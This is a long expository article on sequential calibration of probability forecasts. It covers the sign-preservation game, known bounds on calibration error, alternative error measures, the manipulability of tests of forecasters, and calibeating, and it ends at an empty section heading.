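Suppose the chance of rain is 0.05 for 100 days, 0.15 for the next 100, and so on up to 0.95. A forecaster who rounds to ten midpoints announces the exact chance every day, but the random errors in her ten bins can't offset one another, and her expected cumulative error is about 32. If her list also included 0.5, she could say 0.5 on all 1,000 days. All the days would then share one bin, so a surplus of rain in one period could offset a shortage in another, and her expected error would be about 10. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, give a general version of this example, in which rounding has an error of order T^(2/3) and a constant forecast only √T.

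The constant forecast can leave a gap that never closes. After 250 days the forecaster has predicted 125 rainy days and seen about 33, a gap of about −92. If Nature's strategy is to stop the rain whenever a gap becomes this large, the forecaster can never close it. A forecaster who knows the strategy will foresee this, but she then needs another way to avoid accumulating noise in ten separate bins. She has to pool days with different chances of rain in a way that leaves gaps later weather is likely to close.

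### Choosing the direction of a gap

If the gap at forecast d is positive, the forecaster can shrink it by d − p_t on average by announcing d again on a later day when p_t is below d. If the gap is negative, the forecaster needs a day when p_t is above d.

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.62 for 2,500 days. If the forecaster says 0.62 throughout, noise typically leaves a gap of about 24 days, of random sign. If she says 0.60, the expected gap is +50, about twice the typical noise, so the gap is very likely to be positive. Her error is larger, but she has chosen its direction. If the chance of rain then falls to 0.5, she can keep saying 0.60, which reduces the gap by 0.1 a day on average and cancels it in about 500 days. If the chance were about to rise instead, she would have done better to say 0.64 and build up a negative gap.

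But if Nature randomises, she does not know which way the chance of rain will move next. Dagan and colleagues use a simpler game, without weather or probabilities, to study her choice of direction.

### Sign preservation with reuse

The game uses a row of n empty cells and lasts at most s rounds. One player, the pointer, corresponds to Nature, and the other, the labeller, to the forecaster. In each round:

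1. The pointer either ends the game or points to an empty cell j.
2. The labeller may erase any minus signs to the left of j and any plus signs to the right of j.
3. The labeller writes a plus or a minus in cell j.

The pointer tries to maximize the number of signs on the board at the end, and the labeller tries to minimize it. When both play optimally, this number is opt(n, s). The game is called sign preservation *with reuse* because the pointer may return to a cell after the labeller has erased its sign. In Qiao and Valiant's original version, the pointer can choose each cell only once.

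Each cell stands for a short interval of rain probabilities, ordered from dry on the left to wet on the right. When the pointer chooses a cell, Nature sets the chance of rain within that interval for a while. A plus means that the forecaster announced slightly less than the true chance and built up a positive gap. If the pointer later moves to the left of that cell, the weather becomes drier and she can repair the gap, so the labeller may erase the plus. A minus stands for a negative gap, which she can repair when the weather turns wetter. The signs left at the end are the gaps she never repaired.

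In one short game on four cells, the labeller always writes a minus in cells 1 and 3 and a plus in cells 2 and 4, and erases every sign that the rules allow.

| Round | Pointer chooses | Labeller erases | Labeller writes | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 2 | Nothing | + | · + · · |
| 2 | Cell 3 | Nothing | − | · + − · |
| 3 | Cell 4 | − in cell 3 | + | · + · + |
| 4 | Cell 3 | + in cell 4 | − | · + − · |
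| 5 | Cell 1 | + in cell 2 | − | − · − · |

The pointer never gets more than two signs against these labels, however long the game lasts. Apart from the newest sign, the only signs that can remain are pluses to the left of the last chosen cell and minuses to its right. With these labels, that leaves at most the sign in cell 3 if the pointer last chose cell 1 or 2, and at most the sign in cell 2 if it last chose cell 3 or 4. The pointer can guarantee two signs against any labeller by choosing cell 2, then moving right if she writes a plus and left if she writes a minus. So opt(4, s) = 2 for every s ≥ 2.

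A labeller who always writes a plus does much worse, because the pointer moves from left to right and keeps all four signs. On long boards, no fixed set of labels works well. At least half of the cells have the same label, and the pointer can keep every sign by visiting only those cells, from left to right if they are pluses and from right to left if they are minuses. To leave fewer than half the cells filled, the labeller must respond to the pointer's earlier choices.

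### Why fewer signs mean a smaller error

A rough calculation shows how the number of remaining signs affects the calibration error. With n bins, noise again contributes about √(nT) and rounding about T/n, which is T/n² per bin. Suppose the forecaster can repair the rounding error in all but n^(1−ε) of the bins. The total from rounding then falls to

n^(1−ε) × T/n² = T/n^(1+ε)

Since rounding now costs less, she can use a coarser list, which reduces the noise as well. The two contributions are equal when n = T^(1/(3+2ε)), and the cumulative error is then of order

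T^((2+ε)/(3+2ε))

If ε is zero, this is the T^(2/3) from ordinary rounding, with T^(1/3) bins. Any positive ε gives a lower exponent.

The full proof has to handle the case where Nature returns to a chance of rain whose cell still has a sign in it, a move the pointer is not allowed to make. If the forecaster repeated her earlier forecast, the gap could grow without adding a sign to the board. She therefore runs many games at once, on boards with coarser and finer cells, and limits the rounding error in each cell. For each cell she records only the rounding part of the gap, the sum of p_t − d, because she knows p_t and cannot control the noise.

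Each day the forecaster first looks for an old forecast whose recorded error is larger than 1 and would shrink if she used it again today. If there is one, she announces it. Otherwise she picks the coarsest board on which the cell containing p_t is below its limit. If that cell is empty, the labeller for that game chooses its sign. She then announces a value slightly below p_t if the sign is plus, or slightly above it if the sign is minus.

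The forecaster moves to finer cells only after Nature has spent enough days in a region to fill the coarser ones. This limits the number of different forecasts she uses, and therefore the noise. Dagan and colleagues need about (log T)² games for this. Dai and Fishelson later reduced the number to about log T.

### How the labeller clears the board

The labeller aims to leave at most a constant times n^α × t^β signs of each kind after t rounds on n cells, with α + β less than 1. When t equals n, this bound is a constant times n^(α + β), which grows more slowly than n.

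Her strategy is recursive. She splits the board into two halves and runs a separate copy of the strategy on each half. Each copy splits its half again, and so on down to single cells. If the pointer visits both halves equally often and the labeller ignores the erasures between them, the two bounds add up to

2 × (n/2)^α × (t/2)^β = 2^(1−α−β) × n^α × t^β

This is slightly more than she wants. The excess factor is close to 1 when α + β is close to 1, so she needs to save only a small fixed percentage each time she splits the board.

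If the pointer spends at least two thirds of the rounds in one half, she gets the saving without doing anything. The sum of the two powers t^β is largest when the rounds are split evenly, so an uneven split lowers the bound. With α = β = 0.49, the total is already just below n^α × t^β.

If the pointer keeps moving between the halves, the labeller benefits by erasing signs. When the pointer moves left, she erases every plus in the right half, and when it moves right, she erases every minus in the left half.

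The difficult case is a pointer that moves from the left half to the right half and stays there. Suppose each half on its own would leave 50 pluses and 50 minuses. When the pointer moves to the right half, the labeller erases the 50 minuses on the left. But if the right half then fills up as usual, the board ends with 100 pluses, as many as if she had erased nothing.

She therefore favours minuses in the right half. Suppose this divides the number of pluses there by 1.5 and multiplies the number of minuses by 1.5. Then 33 pluses and 75 minuses remain in the right half, and 83 pluses and 75 minuses remain on the whole board. The larger of the two counts falls from 100 to 83. The extra minuses don't raise it because she has already erased the minuses on the left.

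The labeller cannot know when the pointer has left a half for good. She guesses how long the current stage of the game will last. If the stage lasts longer than that, she starts again with a larger guess. On a single cell, she writes whichever sign she currently favours.

### The equivalence theorem

Dagan and colleagues prove that the game and the calibration problem are linked in both directions:

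- If opt(n, n) is at most of order n^(1−ε) for some positive ε, a forecaster can guarantee an expected cumulative absolute error of order T^(2/3 − ε/18).
- If opt(n, n^α) is at least of order n^β, Nature can force an expected error of order T^((β+1)/(α+2)), up to logarithmic factors.

With α = β = 1, Nature's exponent is also 2/3. So if the pointer could always keep a fixed share of n cells filled in a game of n rounds, T^(2/3) would be the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. The recursive labelling strategy prevents this, so the forecaster can do better than T^(2/3). Dagan and colleagues do not calculate a value for ε.

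The theorem determines whether the exponent can be lower than 2/3, but it does not give an exact rate for calibration even if the game is solved exactly. For example, if opt(n, n) were of order n^0.9, the two statements would show only that the best exponent is between 0.633 and 0.661.

### An efficient forecaster

The minimax step again gives only an existence proof. In July 2026 Zhang replaced it with a daily calculation.

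Zhang's forecaster runs the procedure of Dagan and colleagues with an estimate in place of p_t, chosen from values spaced T^(−1/2) apart. Each morning she tests each value on a copy of the procedure to see which forecast it would produce. For each forecast she keeps a running total of past outcomes minus past estimates. She then draws today's estimate at random, with odds chosen so that these totals grow very little on average whether or not it rains. Choosing the odds is a small game with two columns, like the one in the daily hedging procedure, and the correction follows Blackwell's approach.

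The running totals measure the extra error from using estimates. Their combined size is of the same order as the noise the forecaster would face if she knew p_t, because she uses few different forecasts. The expected cumulative error is of order T^(2/3 − ε/18) × log T, with the same unspecified ε.

The total running time is of order T^(7/2) × log T. If the constant is one, 1,000 days take about 3 × 10^11 steps, which an ordinary computer can manage, and a million days take about 2 × 10^22. Zhang notes that any improvement in the labeller's strategy would also improve the efficient forecaster.

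### The first explicit exponent

In October 2026 Dai and Fishelson proved that a forecaster can keep the expected cumulative absolute error to order T^0.662942288. They simplified the labeller's strategy, which let them search for good parameters by computer. The labeller first runs separate copies on the two halves of the board. Once both halves have been visited enough, she switches for a while to a new copy that covers the whole board and favours one sign. The proof counts the pluses in the left half and the minuses in the right half separately, because the labeller cannot erase these when the pointer visits the opposite half.

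The resulting bound on the number of signs is

opt(n, t) ≤ constant × n^0.0082540892 × t^0.9574603467

The value of ε is therefore

1 − 0.0082540892 − 0.9574603467 = 0.0342855641

Dai and Fishelson also prove that the exponent (2+ε)/(3+2ε) from the rough calculation is correct for bounds of this form. Substituting their ε gives

2.0342855641 / 3.0685711282 ≈ 0.6629422878

which is just below the exponent they state. With the same ε, the earlier formula 2/3 − ε/18 would have given about 0.66476, so the new conversion roughly doubles the improvement over 2/3.

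A further numerical search lowered the exponent by only about 6 × 10^(−9). A substantially lower exponent will probably require a different labelling strategy or a different analysis of the current one.

The improvement is tiny in practice. Ignoring constants, it reduces the error by about 5% over a million days, and by half only after about 10^81 days. The constant in the bound on opt(n, t) is also enormous, about 2 × 10^20, so in a game of n rounds the bound is lower than n only if the board has more than about 10^593 cells. In any game of realistic length, rounding has the better proven guarantee. The new exponent matters because it shows that T^(2/3) is not the best achievable rate.

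### What Nature can force

The simplest lower bound comes from a fair coin, which forces an absolute error of order √T on every forecaster. A forecaster who always says 50% has an expected error of about 0.4√T, or about 400 over a million days. Nobody had proved a stronger lower bound until 2020.

Stronger bounds are hard to prove because the forecaster can make up for earlier errors in so many ways. Qiao and Valiant describe a game in which a fair coin decides the weather for the first third of the days, every day in the second third is wet, and every day in the last third is dry. If the forecaster says 50% throughout the first third, she will probably have a gap of order √T. If too few of those days were wet, she can keep saying 50% in the second third until the gap is gone, and if too many were wet, she can do the same in the last third. On the remaining days she says 100% or 0% and makes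 no error.

Nature can prevent some of these repairs by stopping early. Suppose the cumulative error reaches B before the last day. Either the positive gaps or the negative gaps must then add up to at least B/2. If the positive gaps do, Nature makes every remaining day wet. Rain cannot reduce a positive gap, so an error of at least B/2 remains at the end. If the negative gaps do, Nature makes every remaining day dry, with the same result. Nature therefore needs to cause a large error at only one moment in the game.

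Qiao and Valiant call their other technique *sidestepping*. Nature starts with a chance of rain of 1/2. If the gap at 50% becomes positive, Nature raises the chance to 3/4, and if it becomes negative, Nature lowers the chance to 1/4. In both cases, saying 50% again makes the gap larger on average. From 3/4, Nature moves to 7/8 or 5/8 according to the sign of the new gap, and so on.

Each move halves the range of probabilities that Nature can still use. After about log T moves, the remaining choices are so close that the forecaster can use one forecast for all of them. By itself, this strategy forces an error of at most about √(T log T). Qiao and Valiant forced a larger error by letting the forecaster repair some gaps and protecting a substantial share of the rest. They introduced the sign game to analyse this trade-off, and proved a lower bound of order T^0.528 on the error.

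Dagan and colleagues raised the exponent to 0.54389, using a Nature that ignores the forecasts. The smallest version of their strategy uses four cells and two rounds. The pointer tosses a coin to choose between cells 2 and 3, then tosses again to choose between cells 1 and 4. The labeller's first sign survives with probability one half, whichever sign it is. The second sign always survives, so 1.5 signs remain on average.

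In the forecasting game, Nature sets the chance of rain at 1/2 or 5/8 for the first half of the days, and at 3/8 or 3/4 for the second half. During the first half, the forecaster cannot tell whether the second half will be wetter or drier, so she has only an even chance of building up a gap that she can repair.

The general strategy has two whole-number parameters, d and k. The pointer plays C(d, k) rounds on a board of C(d, k) × 2^(d−k) cells, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of d. Every sign survives with probability at least 2^(−k), whichever sign the labeller writes. The four-cell version has d = 2 and k = 1. The exponent of 0.54389 comes from taking d large and k about 15% of d.

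This Nature does not react to the forecasts, which matters because a lower bound for a reactive opponent, such as Qiao and Valiant's, does not automatically hold for weather fixed in advance. In many prediction problems, an opponent who reacts to the player's choices can do no more damage than one who fixes everything in advance. Ji and Gu point out that the standard argument for this does not apply to absolute calibration error in general, because no deterministic forecaster can keep that error small.

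### The remaining range in days

The best possible exponent lies between 0.54389 and 0.662942288. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) calls the optimal rate "a long-standing open question" with only partial progress so far.

The exponents affect how many rounds a forecaster needs to reach an average error of 1%. If her cumulative error after T rounds is T^a, her average error is T^(a−1), which equals 0.01 when T = 100^(1/(1−a)). The table sets all constants to one.

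| Result | Exponent a | Days for an average error of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound from rounding | 0.66667 | 1,000,000 |
| Upper bound of Dai and Fishelson | 0.66294 | 858,000 |
| Lower bound of Dagan and colleagues | 0.54389 | 24,300 |
| Lower bound of Qiao and Valiant | 0.528 | 17,300 |
| Lower bound from coin tosses | 0.5 | 10,000 |

The best procedure would therefore need between 24,300 and 858,000 days, or about 67 to 2,350 years. The upper figure is about 35 times the lower one.

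These figures compare only the exponents, because the constants are far from one at both ends of the range. In the lower bound, the step from signs to weather alone multiplies the error by about 1/1,200. The constant for rounding is known more precisely, and Hart's refined calculation shows that rounding guarantees an expected error of 1% after 676,600 days. This is fewer than the 858,000 days that the better exponent appears to give.

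## Applying the argument to other error measures and to tests of forecasters

Hart's proof uses very little about calibration itself. It needs a finite game and a measure of error that stays small when the forecaster knows Nature's strategy. Researchers have therefore reused it for other measures of error, and for tests that try to tell experts from impostors. The recipe has five steps:

1. Make the game finite. Fix the number of days and the list of allowed forecasts, and let the error of the completed record be the payoff.
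2. Reply to a known opponent. The forecaster works out the true chance of rain each day and announces the nearest forecast on her list.
3. Bound the error of this reply. Separate rounding from noise, and limit the noise with a concentration bound, an inequality that says how far a random total is likely to stray from its expected value.
4. Apply the minimax theorem. The forecaster then has one strategy with the same bound against every opponent.
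5. Look for an algorithm. The theorem does not supply one, but a small game each day can often replace the single large one.

A new measure of error mainly changes the length of the list and the concentration bound.

### Step calibration error

Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, pool all the days on which the forecast was at or below some threshold α. The step calibration error is the largest surplus or shortage of rain at any threshold:

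largest value, over all α, of |Σ (a_t − c_t) over the days with c_t ≤ α|

In the earlier record of 300 days with forecasts of 29.99% and 30.01%, the smooth calibration error is close to zero. But a threshold of 30% separates the two forecasts. On the 100 days with forecasts below the threshold, the forecaster predicted about 30 days of rain and it rained on 80, so the step error is about 50.

A small step error limits the extra loss of a traveller who acts on a threshold. Suppose carrying an umbrella gives her a loss of α and getting wet gives her a loss of 1, so she carries it when the forecast is above α. Compared with carrying it every day, her extra loss is the sum of a_t − α over the days with forecasts at or below α. On those days c_t is at most α, so the extra loss is at most the sum of a_t − c_t, which is at most the step error. By a similar calculation, her extra loss compared with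 never carrying an umbrella is at most twice the step error.

For the minimax proof, Qiao and Zhao allow only multiples of 1/√T as forecasts. Rounding moves each probability by at most 1/(2√T), which adds at most √T/2 to the error over the whole game. The noise at a given threshold is a sum of daily surprises, and Hoeffding's inequality makes a sum much larger than √T very unlikely. There are only about √T thresholds to check, so one can add up their probabilities of a large error. The expected step error is at most

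√T/2 + √(T ln(2m)/2)

where m is the number of allowed forecasts. This is of order √(T log T). For a million days and 1,001 forecasts it is about 2,450, whereas Hart's bound on the cumulative absolute error is about 9,450 even with the best number of midpoints.

The list of forecasts can be longer than Hart's because gaps of opposite sign now cancel. With a million days spread evenly over 1,001 forecasts and a chance of rain near one half, noise would leave a gap in each bin with an average size of about 12.6 days. The absolute error is the sum of these sizes, about 12,600. The step error adds the gaps with their signs, from the lowest forecast upwards, and the total is typically several hundred. Qiao and Zhao also use Blackwell's approachability theorem to turn the existence proof into an efficient algorithm.

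They chose this measure partly because it discourages forecasters from exaggerating their uncertainty. An older measure, the U-calibration error, is the largest regret that any listener with bounded payoffs can have relative to the best fixed action. Suppose the chance of rain is 20% in the first half of the game and 80% in the second. An honest forecaster has a U-calibration error of order √T because of noise. If she says 40% and 60% instead, her expected error is almost zero, because almost certainly no listener would have done better with a fixed action. But her step error is about T/10, because in the first half she predicted twice as much rain as fell.

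No error measure that limits every listener's regret can always reward honesty. Qiao and Zhao describe a Nature that starts with a chance of rain of one half, raises it very slightly after each wet day and lowers it after each dry one, halving the size of the change every time. Every wet day therefore has a chance of rain below the final value, and every dry day has one above it. A forecaster who announces the exact chances has a step error proportional to T, while one who says 50% every day has an error of order √T. The rounding reply avoids the large error because it gives nearly all these days the same few forecasts.

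### The loss to decision makers

Step error compares the traveller with someone who does the same thing every day. Hu and Wu (2024) use a more demanding comparison in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. After the game, they replace each forecast with the frequency of rain in its bin and measure how much better the listener would have done. Their *calibration decision loss* is the largest average improvement in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) describes it as the worst swap regret of any listener facing such a problem.

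In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster says 0.4 on half the days, when it rains 20% of the time, and 0.6 on the other half, when it rains 80% of the time. K_T is 0.2. A traveller who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% loses nothing, since the corrected forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 lead to the same actions. A traveller with a threshold of 30% takes an umbrella on the 0.4 days, when she should leave it at home. If carrying the umbrella is a loss of 0.3 and getting wet is a loss of 1, this mistake adds 0.1 to her expected loss on half the days, or 0.05 per day on average.

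The decision loss is at most 2K_T and at least Q_T, so any calibrated procedure also makes it small. Hu and Wu give an efficient randomised algorithm whose expected cumulative decision loss is of order √T × log T. The bound 2K_T cannot guarantee a rate this low, because Nature can force an absolute error of order T^0.54389.

A rough calculation for the rounding reply explains the difference. Over a million days, with 1,000 possible forecasts and a chance of rain spread evenly over [0,1], K_T is about 0.01 because noise affects every bin. A traveller with a threshold of one half makes a mistake only if the forecast and the frequency in its bin lie on opposite sides of one half. This can happen only in a few dozen bins, where the frequency is so close to one half that the mistake adds little to her loss. Her average loss is about 0.00013.

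The calculation also suggests using a list of about √T forecasts. With fewer, rounding can add more than √T to the loss. A much longer list lets Nature concentrate the days in many bins near someone's threshold, where noise causes more mistakes. Any forecaster has a loss of at least order √T when the outcomes are fair coin flips, so Hu and Wu's rate is optimal apart from the logarithm.

Also in 2024, Roth and Shi independently obtained a swap regret of order √(T log T) times the number of actions available to the listener. Hu and Wu's bound does not depend on the number of actions, but it relies on there being two outcomes. Hu and colleagues point out that Nature then has only two loss functions to choose from each day, one for rain and one for no rain. The bound also does not cover log loss, which is unbounded and needs KL-calibration.

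### Distance from calibration

The calibration distance, the smallest total change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated, requires an additional step. It is awkward to bound directly because the corrected record must give each day a single forecast. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* first allows the correction to split a day among several forecasts, for example by moving half of it to 0.3 and half to 0.4. This relaxed distance is at most twice the smooth calibration error. Returning to a single forecast for each day adds at most order √T.

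It is therefore enough to find a reply with a smooth error of order √T. The list contains every multiple of 1/T, so rounding adds at most 1 to the smooth error over the whole game. The concentration bound must cover all of the infinitely many smooth weightings of the forecasts at once. Each weighting changes slowly, so a limited number of them can approximate the rest. A known result from online learning then bounds the largest noise by order √T. The minimax theorem gives a strategy with the same rate. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues later gave a deterministic algorithm with the explicit bound 2√T + 1.

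### Many groups and several properties

A forecaster can be calibrated overall while predicting too much rain in winter and too little in summer. *Multicalibration* requires small calibration error within every group on a given list. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends it to predictions of several related quantities, such as the mean, variance and skewness of the length of a patient's hospital stay.

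Some of these quantities can be calibrated only together. Suppose half the patients always stay one day and the rest always stay two. The variance is zero for each kind of patient, so a correct predictor of variance predicts zero for everyone, but the bin containing all these patients has a variance of 1/4. If the predictor also predicts the mean, the two kinds of patient fall into different bins, each with zero variance.

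With Q possible values for each of k quantities, there are about Q^k bins. After T observations, rounding contributes an average error of order 1/Q, and noise contributes an error of order √(Q^k/T). These errors are equal when T is about Q^(k+2), so reaching an error of ε requires about 1/ε^(k+2) observations. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 requires 10,000 patients for two quantities and 100,000 for three. Adding groups requires few extra observations, of order log(number of groups)/ε².

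Lu and colleagues solve a minimax problem in each round instead of one for the whole game. For each group, they consider every way of assigning a plus or minus sign to each bin's error, and give each combination a weight that grows exponentially with its past error. The predictor then randomises so that the round's weighted error is small for every possible distribution of the outcome. She can do this because, if she knew the distribution, she could announce the nearest grid point. Averaging the prediction rules from all the rounds gives a rule for new patients.

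Lu and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the exponent k + 2 for two or more quantities, even with few groups. Earlier work had established the corresponding exponent of 3 for a single mean, which is Hart's rate. Ordinary calibration allows a better rate because the forecaster can cancel one error with another. With suitable groups, a small multicalibration error requires predictions to be close to the true values, which prevents most of this cancellation.

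The table compares the lists and rates, ignoring constants.

| Measure | Number of possible forecasts | Cumulative error |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute calibration error, with rounding | T^(1/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Step calibration error | √T | √(T log T) |
| Calibration decision loss | √T | √T × log T |
| Distance from calibration | T | √T |
| Multicalibration for k quantities | T^(k/(k+2)) | T^((k+1)/(k+2)) |

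### Passing a test without knowing anything

The same argument raises a problem for testing experts. A test is a rule that passes or fails a forecaster based on the completed record of forecasts and weather. A reasonable test should rarely fail an expert who announces the true chance of rain each day. Alvaro Sandroni proved in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) that if such an expert fails with probability at most ε whatever process generates the weather, then someone who knows nothing about the process has a randomized strategy that also fails with probability at most ε, whatever the weather.

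For example, a tester could compare the number of rainy days with the number predicted over 1,000 days, and fail the forecaster if they differ by 70 or more. By Hoeffding's inequality, an honest expert fails with probability at most 0.011%. The tester could add 19 similar comparisons, such as for Mondays, days after rain, or days with forecasts above 80%. An honest expert would fail at least one of the 20 with probability at most 0.22%. By Sandroni's theorem, an impostor who knows the list of comparisons can do equally well.

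To prove it, let the payoff be 1 if the forecaster fails the test and 0 if she passes. For each random process that Nature might use, the forecaster can reply with its true conditional probabilities, which keeps the expected payoff at or below ε. By the minimax theorem, she therefore has a single mixed strategy that keeps the expected payoff at or below ε for every sequence of weather.

This proof does not round the forecasts, because a test may treat 0.32 and 0.35 differently, so the forecaster must be free to announce any number between 0 and 1. The game can still be treated as finite. There are 2^T sequences of weather, and a deterministic plan either passes or fails on each, so there are at most 2^(2^T) different patterns of results.

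Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, give a simplified version in which the forecasts and the true chances all come from one finite list, but this version is wrong as stated. Suppose the list contains only 1/2 and a forecaster fails the test if it rains on all ten days. If a fair coin decides whether it rains each day, an honest forecaster fails with probability 1/1,024. But if it does rain every day, a forecaster who can say only 1/2 is certain to fail, because she has no other numbers with which to respond to the rain.

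### Tests as bets

Vovk and Shafer's main theorem does not have this problem. Their tester is a sceptic who starts with one unit of money and bets against the forecasts. Each morning he announces a function S(p), the size of his bet if the forecast turns out to be p. A positive bet is on rain and a negative one is on dry weather. After the forecast p and the weather a, his capital changes by

S(p) × (a − p)

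The sceptic may never bet so much that his capital could fall below zero. If the forecasts are the true chances of rain, his expected gain is zero. His chance of ever multiplying his money by 20 is then at most 5%, by Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality from a single day to the whole of a fair game. A sceptic who multiplies his money many times over therefore has evidence against the forecaster.

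The forecaster chooses each day's forecast by solving a small minimax game against the sceptic. If she knew the chance of rain, she could announce it and make his expected gain zero. By the minimax theorem, she therefore has a random forecast that makes his expected gain as small as she likes whether or not it rains, provided her list of possible forecasts is fine enough. Suppose he bets one unit on rain if the forecast is below one half and one unit on dry weather otherwise. She can say 0.49 or 0.50 with equal probability. If it rains, he gains 0.51 or loses 0.50. If it stays dry, he loses 0.49 or gains 0.50. His average gain is 0.005 in both cases, and she can use finer lists on later days so that these gains add up to very little over the whole game.

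The sceptic may change his bets every day and use any outside information, as long as he announces S before the forecaster moves. Nature may react to earlier forecasts, and the game has no fixed end. The sceptic can run several tests at once by giving each a share of his money, since he gets rich if any one of them succeeds. He can also test properties other than calibration, such as the law of the iterated logarithm, which gives the rate at which the difference between observed frequencies and true probabilities should shrink.

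If S is continuous, the forecaster does not need to randomise. As in the deterministic procedure for continuous calibration, she announces a forecast at which S is zero, or announces 0 or 1 if S has no zero, and the sceptic cannot gain. Vovk and Shafer add that a bet with a jump at one half is not computable, since no program can decide whether a forecast known only to finitely many digits is exactly one half.

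### Which tests impostors cannot pass

An endless game has infinitely many plans, so von Neumann's theorem does not cover tests that judge the whole record. In *Many Inspections Are Manipulable* (2008), Eran Shmaya instead used the logician Donald Martin's theorem about infinite games to show that an impostor can pass any test that honest experts pass, provided the set of passing records is a Borel set. Every set that a tester could describe in practice is Borel. Shmaya also used the axiom of choice to prove that there are other tests an impostor cannot pass, but nobody could carry them out.

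Instead of asking for daily forecasts, a tester can demand a complete theory before the first day, with a chance of rain for every day after every possible history. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008) that an impostor can still pass by drawing a theory at random if the decision to reject a theory on a given day depends only on what it predicted up to that day. Tests that impostors cannot pass exist, but they must use predictions about situations that have not yet arisen. For example, a tester might reject a theory on day 50 partly because of what it predicts for day 100. She cannot run such a test on someone who announces only one forecast each morning.

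Impostors also have no guarantee of passing tests that some honest experts fail. Suppose a forecaster needs a Brier score below 0.1 to pass. An expert who knows that a fair coin decides the weather will almost certainly fail over a long period, so this test does not satisfy the premise of Sandroni's theorem. Knowledge helps a forecaster pass when the weather is predictable, but the test penalises experts for unpredictable weather. It would be fairer to compare two people who forecast the same days.

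### Beating a rival by her calibration error

Foster and Hart propose such a comparison in *Calibeating*. A rival announces a forecast each day, and the new forecaster hears it before announcing her own. She *calibeats* the rival if, in the long run, her Brier score is lower than the rival's by at least the rival's calibration error Q. Equivalently, her Brier score is no higher than the rival's refinement score, which is the Brier score the rival would have had with the correct label on every bin. She has to correct the labels during the game, before she knows the final frequencies.

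A simple rule is enough: when the rival says 70%, announce the past frequency of rain on days when the rival said 70%. Foster and Hart improve the guarantee by moving this number slightly towards one half. If the rival is using a forecast for the k-th time and r of the earlier k − 1 days were wet, the new forecaster says

(r + 1/2)/k

The proof follows the sum of squared deviations from the bin's own average. If ā is the average of the first k − 1 days, the k-th day adds (1 − 1/k)(a − ā)² to this sum. The new forecaster's squared loss that day is larger by at most 1/(4k). Over n days, her total loss therefore exceeds the loss with the best label by at most

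(1/4)(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n)

Suppose the rival says 70% on days when it rains 40% of the time. The table gives total squared losses over those days.

| Days in the bin | Rival's loss | Loss with the label 40% | Most the new forecaster can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 3.13 |
| 100 | 33 | 24 | 25.3 |
| 1,000 | 330 | 240 | 241.9 |

The last column holds for any order of wet and dry days. For example, if the ten days are wet, dry, dry, wet, dry, dry, wet, dry, wet and dry, the new forecaster's first four forecasts are 0.5, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.375, and her total loss is 3.06. She is ahead of the rival but has not yet recovered the whole calibration error. Foster and Hart prove that no procedure can guarantee a total excess that grows more slowly than (ln n)/4, so this rule is essentially the best possible.

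### Calibeating with calibrated forecasts

The simple rule keeps changing its forecasts, so it can leave many bins with only one or two days in them. Its forecasts may then be badly miscalibrated, and another forecaster could calibeat them in turn. Foster and Hart use the minimax theorem to show that the new forecaster can be calibrated as well.

The forecaster has a separate list of forecasts for each number the rival might announce. If the rival says 30%, she might choose from 0.05, 0.15 and so on, and if the rival says 70%, from 0.051, 0.151 and so on. No number appears on two lists, so all the days in one of her bins fall in a single bin of the rival's. Splitting a bin cannot increase the average variance within it, so her refinement score is never worse than the rival's. Her Brier score is therefore at most the rival's refinement score plus her own calibration error.

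The forecaster now needs only a small calibration error. Nature controls both the weather and the rival. If the forecaster knows nature's joint strategy for both, she computes the chance of rain given the record and the rival's announcement, then rounds it to the nearest number on the appropriate list. By the minimax theorem, she has one strategy that achieves the same bound on calibration error against every combination of weather and rival.

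Foster and Hart do not try to optimise this bound, but the earlier visit-by-visit calculation applies with more bins. If the rival uses m forecasts and each list contains N midpoints, shifted by negligible amounts to keep the lists separate, the forecaster's expected calibration error is at most about

1/(4N²) + (mN/(4T))(1 + ln(T/(mN)))

For ten rival forecasts, 30 midpoints and a million days, this is about 0.001. If the rival has a Q of 0.01, the new forecaster's Brier score is on average at least 0.009 lower than the rival's, and she is also calibrated. She can run a separate copy of the daily hedging procedure for each number the rival uses to compute her forecasts.

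She can also calibeat several rivals by sorting the days according to all their forecasts together. The drawback is that the number of groups grows quickly, since three rivals with ten possible forecasts each produce up to 1,000 combinations. Foster and Hart give more complicated procedures with smaller errors for this case.

### Beating the rival under every scoring rule

A better Brier score may not help a particular listener. Consider 100 days, of which 50 are wet, and two perfectly calibrated forecasters. A listener must guess each day whether it will rain.

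| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Listener's wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 80% on 50 days, 20% on 50 days | 0.16 | 20 |
| New forecaster | 100% on 20 days, 0% on 20 days, 50% on 60 days | 0.15 | 30 |

The new forecaster calibeats the rival, but the listener does better with the rival. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart make the same point with the spherical score, another bounded proper scoring rule. Calibration carries over from the Brier score to every bounded proper rule, but refinement does not, because different rules can give different rankings to the same two ways of sorting the days.

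The forecaster can calibeat the rival under all bounded proper scoring rules at once if she sorts the days into bins by both her forecast and the rival's, and is calibrated within each bin. This works because every proper score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, and splitting bins never makes refinement worse. The separate lists in the minimax proof already ensure calibration within these bins, since each of her forecasts identifies the rival's.

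Announcing the past frequency in the rival's bin also works for scoring rules whose losses change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the forecast. It can fail for rules with jumps, because a small error in estimating a frequency near the jump may change a listener's decision every time.

### Recalibrating an existing forecaster

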